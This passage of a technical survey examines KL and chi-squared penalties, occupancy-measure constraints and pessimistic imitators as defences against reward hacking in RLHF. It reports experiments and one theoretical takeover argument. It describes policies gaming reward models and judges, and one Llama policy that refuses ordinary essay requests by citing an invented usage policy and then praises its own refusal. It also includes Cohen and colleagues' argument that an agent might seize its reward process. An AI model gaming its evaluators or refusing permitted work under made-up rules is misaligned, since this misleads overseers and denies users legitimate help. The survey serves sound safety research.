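where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's reference probability is multiplied by an amount that grows in proportion to the score, while under KL the multiplier grows exponentially. In the running example at λ = 1, the exploit's probability is 0.5%. If the exploit's score doubles to 20, this rises to 1.0%. The same change raised it from 0.8% to 8.8% under the KL penalty at β = 4. The best true reward at any λ is 2.81, near λ = 0.3.

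Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a statistical reason to prefer chi-squared. They study offline preference learning, where the policy trains only on a fixed set of labeled response pairs sampled from the reference policy. Some errors may be unavoidable because the data contain too little information. But they argue that existing methods also use the data inefficiently, because a KL penalty doesn't account for uncertainty in the learned reward.

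Chi-squared divergence tracks it more closely. If we estimate a new policy's average reward by reweighting the reference policy's answers, the average squared weight is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so the estimate gets noisier as this divergence grows. Huang and colleagues call the average squared weight a coverage coefficient. In the running example, it is 3.3 for a policy that always gives the careful answer and 1,000 for one that always gives the exploit, because the data contain many careful answers but hardly any exploits.

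An algorithm without enough protection against uncertain rewards may need enough data to cover every policy it could choose, including the one with a coefficient of 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that, with chi-squared regularisation, the amount of data required depends only on the coverage of the policy we want to match. This also guarantees that the result is never much worse than the reference policy. Their algorithm changes one line of DPO to penalise a mix of chi-squared and KL.

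The guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind if no single score can explain people's preferences, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their theory also assumes that the errors come from limited data, so it doesn't cover labellers who consistently prefer flattery.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues allow for errors that more data would not correct. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour, and the two can differ by any amount elsewhere. Their definition of reward hacking adds this correlation as a condition.

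Let G_P and G_T be the gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy, and let σ_P and σ_T be the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Their main theorem states that

G_T/σ_T ≥ (1/ρ) × [G_P/σ_P − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference. The proof is short. First, rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Then subtract ρ times the rescaled true reward from the rescaled proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and its variance under the reference is 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of this part by at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²). Any gain in proxy reward beyond that must come with a gain in true reward.

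The correlation in the running example is 0.79, despite the exploit. Unlike KL, the theorem's bound separates the good policy from the bad one. For the policy that nearly always gives the careful answer, it guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.65, and the actual rise is 1.38. For the policy that gives the exploit one time in ten, it guarantees only that true reward falls by at most 1.26, and the actual fall is 1.10.

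The theorem also gives a training objective, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − ρ²). In the example, λ is 0.59, and the best policy gives the careful answer 97.7% of the time and the exploit 2.3%, for a true reward of 2.70.

However, the developer has to know ρ, and this correlation depends on the rare answers that a small sample misses. A developer who compares the two rewards on 300 sampled answers has a 74% chance of seeing no exploit. The rewards then match perfectly, so ρ appears to be 1 and λ comes out as zero, which removes the penalty.

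The theorem also assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference policy has zero probability of doing, and it does not guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any ρ between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In such a case, the objective would still prevent reward hacking but might not improve the policy.

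### Small changes that add up

For tasks with many steps, the theorem uses the divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits over a whole episode, usually with later steps weighted less. The usual penalty instead compares the policies' action probabilities in each state and averages the result over the states visited, which can give a very different value.

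A hypothetical controller raises or lowers a patient's glucose by one unit at each step. The reference policy raises it half the time, and a new policy raises it 55% of the time. The KL at each step is only 0.005 nats, but after 1,000 steps the new policy has raised glucose by 100 units on average, while the reference policy would rarely end more than 63 units from the start. Near the end, glucose under the new policy is mostly at levels that the reference policy almost never reaches.

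Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects a whole family of limits on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, however the developer scales them. Their proof uses a state whose only exit leads to a worse state that the policy can never leave. If the reference policy exits with probability 1% at each step and the new one with probability 2%, the two differ only slightly at each step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the worse state rises from a half to about two thirds. With a long enough horizon, the penalised proxy reward can rise while the true reward falls below the reference policy's.

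When a language model writes a single answer, the KL between occupancy measures equals the sum of the KLs at each token, because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text. The ordinary penalty already uses this sum. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two quantities to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the environment then affects which states the agent reaches.

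They tested both kinds of limit in five environments. In the traffic simulation, a policy trained on average speed alone learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the main road moving but left other cars stuck. The pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, and the glucose proxy rewarded spending less on insulin. In a small grid world, the proxy gave a robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

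Occupancy measures have no simple formula in most environments, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They used its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures and computed a penalty from that ratio, a method they call occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength.

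| Environment | Reference | No constraint | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |
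| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The language-model result gives little reason to choose chi-squared over KL. Each constraint prevented a fall of about seven points, and the 0.13 gap between them could be noise, since the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and chi-squared also tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths across the environments.

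In the glucose task, limits on action probabilities did not beat the reference policy at any strength tested, while limits on occupancy improved on the reference policy's score by about a third. This fits the calculation above, since small reductions in insulin accumulate. Occupancy limits were not always better in other versions of the method. When the researchers compared only the states visited, chi-squared scored −2.18 in the traffic task, barely better than the reference policy. In the pandemic task, the states-only KL version scored −10.24, better than any chi-squared version.

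### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. They also found that the network that estimates the occupancy ratio was undertrained, so ORPO's policies sometimes visited states and actions that the reference policy never did, which violates the theorem's conditions.

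Their alternative considers every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With g for the standardised proxy gain, G_P/σ_P, the guaranteed gain becomes

G_T/σ_T ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

The second square root contains χ² − g² instead of χ². Part of the divergence comes from shifting toward answers with higher proxy scores, and ρ already determines how much that shift is worth. Only the rest of the divergence leaves room for an unpleasant surprise. In the running example, this gives tighter bounds:

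| Policy | Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound from Liu and colleagues | Actual change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always careful | +0.65 | +0.87 | +1.38 |
| Some exploit | −1.26 | −1.10 | −1.10 |

Liu and colleagues tested their max-min method in the same five environments and got far better worst-case rewards than the original ORPO. In traffic, for example, the standardised worst case was −268, compared with −19,600 for ORPO. But max-min training optimises worst-case reward, and these figures leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visited. The results on the true reward are more mixed.

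| Environment | Reference | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

ORPO earned more in three environments, but in the pandemic task it fell below the reference policy. Max-min beat the reference in all five. Training the ratio network more improved ORPO's worst-case rewards but lowered its true reward in traffic and in the tomato grid. A more accurate estimate of the divergence therefore doesn't always produce a policy that earns more true reward.

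The max-min method still requires a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case return, a criterion that does not require the true reward. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose ρ. The choice matters in the tomato grid, where values between 0.2 and 0.6 gave true rewards of 6.65 to 8.24, while every other setting gave about 1 or less, well below the reference policy's 5.96.

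## When the reference policy is an imperfect imitation

A guarantee about distance from the reference policy is only as good as the reference policy itself. For language models, that policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, and the imitation is never perfect. We therefore need to separate three policies:

- The *demonstrator* is the person or group whose behaviour the developers trust.
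- The *imitator* is a model trained to predict what the demonstrator does, and it serves as the reference policy.
- The *trained policy* is what reinforcement learning produces while a constraint holds it near the imitator.

Developers want the trained policy to stay close to the demonstrator, but they can only measure how far it is from the imitator.

### Two small divergences and one large one

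Suppose there are only two actions, one safe and one harmful. The demonstrator never takes the harmful action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the trained policy takes it 5% of the time.

| Divergence | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator from imitator | 0.01 |
| Trained policy from imitator | 0.04 |
| Trained policy from demonstrator | infinite |

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use an example of this kind in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* to show that KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, two points that are both close to a third must be close to each other, but this isn't true of KL. The result also holds when the last figure is finite. If the demonstrator took the harmful action once in a million times, that figure would be 0.49 nats, still 12 times the divergence that the developers can measure.

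Writing t(y) for the demonstrator's probability of answer y, we can see where the difference comes from:

KL(trained‖demonstrator) = KL(trained‖imitator) + Σ p(y) ln [q(y)/t(y)]

The last term measures how much the imitator overestimates the probability of the trained policy's answers. Training an imitator does little to control this term, because it minimises forward KL, which hardly penalises the imitator for occasionally doing things the demonstrator never does. In the running example, suppose the demonstrator gives the plain answer 70% of the time, the careful answer 30% and the exploit never. The usual reference policy is then an excellent imitator, with a KL of only 0.001 nats, but reinforcement learning can still amplify the 0.1% probability it gives the exploit.

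### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues argue that better imitation would not solve the problem, because even an ideal imitator has to be uncertain about situations it has never seen.

The ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every program that could have produced the demonstrator's behaviour. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each action. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

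Any program that predicts the demonstrator well can be modified by adding an instruction to switch to some other behaviour X once event E has occurred. If E has never occurred, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour either. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the modified program has 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. The same is true of every other program and its modified version, so when E occurs, the imitator must give X a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy that always switches to X at that point has a KL divergence of at most about 14 nats from the imitator.

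That limit holds no matter how long X lasts. Suppose the imitator is predicting a teacher's replies in a chat. Its main hypothesis gives an empty reply a 1% probability at each turn. A rival hypothesis, with a weight of one in a million, is that the teacher has stopped talking for good. The table shows the total KL divergence from the imitator for a policy that always stays silent.

| Empty replies in a row | Cost without the rival hypothesis | Cost with it |
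|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 46.1 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 460.5 | 13.8 |

After three empty replies, the two hypotheses are equally likely. Soon afterwards, the imitator assigns high probability to further empty replies, so the policy can keep giving them with almost no added penalty for diverging from the imitator.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem applies this argument to a policy that maximises reward. When an event occurs for the first time, then for any level of expected utility below the best achievable, there is a policy that exceeds that level and whose KL from the imitator over all its remaining actions is at most roughly the length in bits of the added instructions. These instructions specify the event, the utility function and a number that determines when the program stops searching for a better policy. They also include a fixed amount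 of search code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as small.

The bound doesn't depend on how trustworthy the demonstrator is. More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a given time step counts as an event, and some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. A policy could imitate people until such an event, using almost none of its KL budget, and then use the rest to stop imitating them.

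A utility function that adds up rewards can be written in very little code. Cohen and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that the only way for an agent to get near-maximal reward permanently is to take control of the process that sets its reward. If so, a capable agent could take control within a moderate KL budget, even if the people it imitates never would.

These conclusions rest on strong idealisations. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the theorem proves that a bad policy exists near the imitator, not that training would find it. The paper doesn't estimate how long the instructions would be. If they took 1,000 bits, the bound would be about 690 nats, and a budget of 20 nats might still exclude the policy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular budget is unsafe, but it gives reason to doubt that more demonstrations will make a loose budget safe.

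### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a conversation. The unmodified base model played the student and also served as the reference policy. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

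The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, or the penalty stopped the agent from learning. They then designed a policy network that kept to a KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, one output of the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's proposed distribution with the base model's until the KL matched that amount. They gradually raised the budget to a final value of 10 or 20 nats.

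With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also replied with nothing, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more, but empty turns are shorter, so more of them fit into an episode. For example, if a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, an episode would hold six of them and earn 5.4, while 32 silent exchanges of eight tokens would earn 16. The policy also learned to use single instead of double line spacing, which fit still more replies into the episode. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all the allowed divergence trying to produce silence and had moderate success. In both cases, a large share of the divergence occurred in the first few replies, as in the silence calculation above.

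GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually picked the teacher with less training. The table shows how often it picked the first teacher in each pair.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat budget against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat budget against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat budget against 10-nat budget | 17.7% | 14.3% |

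The 95% margins of error are about five points or less, so the preference is clear. But the results come from only three agents for each of the two budgets, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that earned much less reward than the others.

A KL limit can allow a rare exploit to become common even if the reference policy is the demonstrator, so a bad result near the reference policy doesn't by itself show that imperfect imitation is the cause. Cohen and colleagues use a rough estimate to connect their result to imitation. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that teachers repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even that share of real conversations. If they're right, the silent policy is further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. They couldn't measure this, because nobody has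 the probabilities of the process that generated Mixtral's training data.

They also make clear that the experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a policy redirecting an imitator into simple behaviour at a small initial penalty, but not that policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, which the theorem also needs. Silence happens to maximise this reward, but that isn't why it is simple.

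### Total KL and KL per token

Developers often report KL as an average per token. If switching to abnormal behaviour adds KL once and continuing it adds almost none, this average falls as the text gets longer, even though more of the text is abnormal.

Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the KL allowed per token, the teacher's share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens allows the same average as 10 nats over 256 tokens, about 0.04 nats per token, but it produced a much larger share of empty replies. They conclude that practitioners should think in terms of total KL.

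The difference is larger for long outputs. An average of 0.04 nats per token adds up to 40 nats over a 1,000-token answer. That is enough for a policy to always do something that the reference policy would do about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ answers.

More recent work suggests that uneven changes are normal. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It measured how their next-token probabilities changed on competition mathematics problems, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The probabilities had barely changed at most positions, even in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained without a KL penalty. These models had learned to reason better, so concentrated changes aren't a sign of harm. But they do mean that an average over all tokens mostly reflects the tokens that training barely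 affected.

### A reference policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The last term in the KL identity above is then zero or negative, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). Like a Bayesian imitator, the imitator keeps a weight for each hypothesis about the demonstrator. But it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the most credible hypotheses gives it, instead of averaging the predictions. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

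We can apply this to the running example. Suppose two hypotheses remain credible:

| | Weight | Plain | Careful | Exploit | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Second hypothesis | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | |
| Bayesian average | | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Bayesian average is the reference policy we have been using. With a KL penalty of strength 1, it produced a policy that gives the exploit 74% of the time and has a true reward of −6.69. If the pessimistic imitator is the reference instead, the penalty for ever giving the exploit is infinite. The best policy that always answers then gives the careful answer 75% of the time, for a true reward of 2.51.

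A setting α determines which hypotheses count as credible. The imitator ranks hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough relative to the true hypothesis's initial weight, the true hypothesis is very likely to remain in the credible set forever. This gives the guarantee, provided the imitator considered the true hypothesis at the start.

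Sometimes the credible hypotheses disagree so much that no policy is close to the pessimistic imitator, so the trained policy must also be allowed to decline to act and ask for help. The 2022 paper proves that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. The probability therefore tends to zero, but possibly slowly. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the condition and still produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

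This pessimistic imitator is theoretical: nobody can compute it exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis. They also accept that staying near human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

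*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that uses several existing models in a similar way. It draws an output from one of k models at random and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that output, divided by the average across all k. After a set number of rejections, the method abstains. With s = 1 and the two hypotheses in the table as the models, it would never return the exploit, because one of the models gives it zero probability. But if every model had learned the same flaw and gave the exploit the same probability, the ratio would be 1 and the method would accept it. The method chooses outputs from existing models and doesn't supply the reference policy that Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires.

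### When the imitator is falsely certain

The ideal Bayesian imitator assigns probability to too many possibilities to be a reliable constraint. Neural networks can have the opposite problem and give overconfident predictions in situations their training data doesn't cover. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found this in simulated robot control, where the reference policy is a network trained to copy expert movements.

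In each state, such a network predicts a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. It is trained to make accurate predictions only in the states that the expert visited, so the data don't determine σ₀ elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ collapsed towards zero away from the expert's path, which means that the predicted distributions were narrowest in the states with the least data to support them.

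If the trained policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL for a single action variable is

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose the policy has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference policy's by 0.5. The KL is 1.6 nats when the reference policy's standard deviation σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 when it is 0.1, and about 1,300 when it is 0.01. The gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². In unfamiliar states, the penalty therefore outweighs the reward and pulls the policy towards actions that are little more than guesses.

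To test whether the variance was responsible, the researchers fixed the reference policy's mean actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible return and changed only its variance. With lower variance, the KL and the gradients exploded, and the policy being trained learned slowly or its performance collapsed. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty from growing without bound, but it gives the policy no way to identify which of the reference's outputs to ignore. The variance must rise away from the demonstrations so that the penalty weakens there. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the variance from collapsing.

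Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on how similar a state is to those in the data. Its uncertainty is small near the expert's path and grows with distance from it. They tested this on a simulated hand that had to unlatch and open a door, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. Their method reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous leading method, needed four times as many.

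A second test gave every reference policy the Gaussian process's mean actions, which succeed about 80% of the time on their own, and varied only the uncertainty estimates. Policies trained with the neural networks' estimates reached at most 20% success and then got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process's estimates reached nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty estimates caused the difference, at least in this task. The method is harder to apply to large datasets. On a running task with 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

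This remedy conflicts with the one Cohen and colleagues propose. In unfamiliar states, the Gaussian process loosens the constraint so the policy can explore, while the pessimistic imitator tightens it so the policy has to ask for help. Exploration makes sense when the reward is reliable in those states, as it is when the reward depends on whether a door opens. But a learned reward model is most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar states.

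*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It multiplies the KL penalty at each token by a measure of the pretrained model's certainty, so the policy can change more freely where the pretrained model was unsure. In tests of small models on addition, this did better than the standard penalty. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't address overconfidence. Where the pretrained model is certain and wrong, the policy would receive the full penalty just where it needs to change.

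### Does the penalty restrain plans or only wording?

Some readers doubt that a KL penalty limits the decisions that matter most. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks whether limits on policy change explain why language models seem less prone than earlier game-playing systems to meeting an objective in bizarre ways. It also suggests that we want small changes in outcomes, which small changes in actions don't guarantee. One commenter argues that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. They think it prevents gibberish but hardly affects long-term plans, so a model could write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking.

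The numbers partly support this reply. Suppose a policy always carries out a harmful ten-step plan, and the reference policy would choose each step 30% of the time at that point. The plan adds 12 nats to the KL divergence, while a hundred tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001 under the reference policy, add 921. A penalty strong enough to prevent gibberish may therefore barely discourage the plan. But the reply is too strong if it is taken to mean that KL can't restrain plans at all. If the reference policy would follow a plan with probability e⁻³⁰, a total KL limit of 10 nats keeps the trained policy from following it more than about a third of the time, however natural the sentences are.

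In a LessWrong discussion that shares the paper's title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter raises another objection, that staying close to human behaviour stops working as a safety plan once we want an AI to do something people couldn't do themselves. The reply is that learning from rewards also requires extrapolation. If we can extend past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extend our idea of normal behaviour to it too, although normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe. The first commenter answers that rewards extend further, because a person can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if the steps that led to it are nothing like what they would have done.

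This seems right for goals whose success is easy to recognise, but it assumes that the person would also notice any harm along the way. Another commenter suggests testing whether a model's behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. This might help with the silent teacher, because each empty reply soon becomes probable, while a summary of the lesson would immediately look strange. The commenter notes that someone would still have to test whether such summaries get low probabilities.

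## How much KL penalties have reduced reward hacking in experiments

To measure reward hacking, researchers need the true reward as well as the proxy, and asking people to rate every version of a policy is too expensive. Most experiments therefore use a stronger model or an answer key as the true reward. The effect of a KL penalty varied across these experiments. It prevented a near-total collapse in one, made no measurable difference in another, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

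### Gold reward models and the curve of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023; first released in 2022) used a design that later tests have copied. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model replaces human raters and labels pairs of answers. A proxy reward model is trained on those labels, and the policy is trained against the proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer, the researchers could track both rewards throughout training. They varied the sizes of the proxy and the policy, the amount of preference data and the strength of the KL penalty. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

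Optimisation first raised the gold reward and eventually lowered it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, gives the curve fitted to the reinforcement learning results as

R = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, KL is the divergence from that policy, and the constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its dataset. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If we measure KL as a multiple of its value at the peak, every such curve has the same shape:

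| KL relative to the peak | Gain relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |
| 10 | −48% |

A developer who stops at half or twice the ideal KL still gets more than 90% of the possible gain. The KL must exceed 7.4 times its ideal value before the policy becomes worse than the initial one, which meets the definition of reward hacking.

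*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, when GPT-4's judgements serve as the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a new law that accounts for how preference data affects the proxy's accuracy. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97–99% of the variation in results.

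In the original experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL, but did not measurably raise the gold score at that KL. An unpenalised run stopped at the same KL would therefore have done about as well on the gold score.

The higher proxy score is expected, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL, though not the highest true reward. In the running example, the penalised optimum at β = 2 has a KL of 0.29 nats, a proxy reward of 2.52 and a true reward of 1.40. Running the simplest policy-gradient method without a penalty and stopping at 0.29 nats gives a proxy reward of 2.35 and a true reward of 2.33. The unpenalised policy has a higher true reward because training first raises the probability of the careful answer.

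Gao and colleagues cautioned that their result on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and later experiments give some support to this.

### Penalties against a language-model judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the same design with language models as the scorers. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores. Non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to do this from the gold judge's reasoning. The team then used GRPO to train three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

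Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. The training judge gave most of them perfect scores while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores still fell, but later and from a higher peak.

The researchers then added a KL penalty toward the original model, using the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and a Llama-3.1-8B policy. They tried weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and saw similar hacking with all four. This agrees with the 2022 result, although the test covered only one judge and one policy.

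Policies trained with the larger reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge too, but by deceiving it. One Llama policy learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as writing an essay about good habits. It invented a usage policy that banned the request, added text that appeared to mark the end of its answer, and then praised its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found this strategy in all of them. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing about 90% of the time.

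This is a problem for the whole design, because a high gold score may only mean that the policy has learned to fool a stronger model. Checking the training judge against the gold judge in advance would not have revealed the danger. On an agreement index where 100 is perfect, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9. The runs with reasoning judges had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty would have prevented the false refusals.

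### Where the penalty helped

Ackermann and colleagues found clearer benefits in the experiments where they also tested reference resets. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers against reference answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the researchers compared scoring by a program that checked the answer with scoring by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K. All the policies are Qwen 2.5 models.

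| Task and scorer | Policy size | Before | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
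| GSM8K, answer check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, answer check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The largest effect was on the 1.5B policy with a model judge. Without a constraint, its accuracy fell far below its starting point, and with a KL penalty it rose by 18 percentage points. The 0.5B policy fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, but the KL penalty's advantage there was only 3.5 points, within the variation between runs. With an answer check, the penalty lowered the 0.5B policy's accuracy by about 8 points and made little difference at 1.5B.

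The 0.5B GSM8K results are averages over three runs. The 3B AlpacaFarm result and the 1.5B GSM8K results come from single runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but random variation is unlikely to explain the difference between 1.9% and 55.5%. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment comparing KL with chi-squared, a KL penalty also prevented a large fall in true reward.

### How gradient regularisation works

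Gradient regularisation scored highest in every row of the table, without any KL penalty. It maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of the squared size of the reward's gradient. Each update has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient from a batch of scored answers.
2. Shift the parameters slightly along that gradient and compute it again, using the same answers.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to estimate which parameter changes make the gradient larger, and adjust the update to move away from them.

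In one mathematics experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

Like reference resets, the method favours flat regions of the reward, where the proxy tends to be more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues explain this by assuming that the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers. If the proxy scores two similar answers very differently, at least one score must be wrong, so a sharp peak in the proxy suggests an error. In the GSM8K runs with a model judge, the gradient grew as the policy started to exploit the judge.

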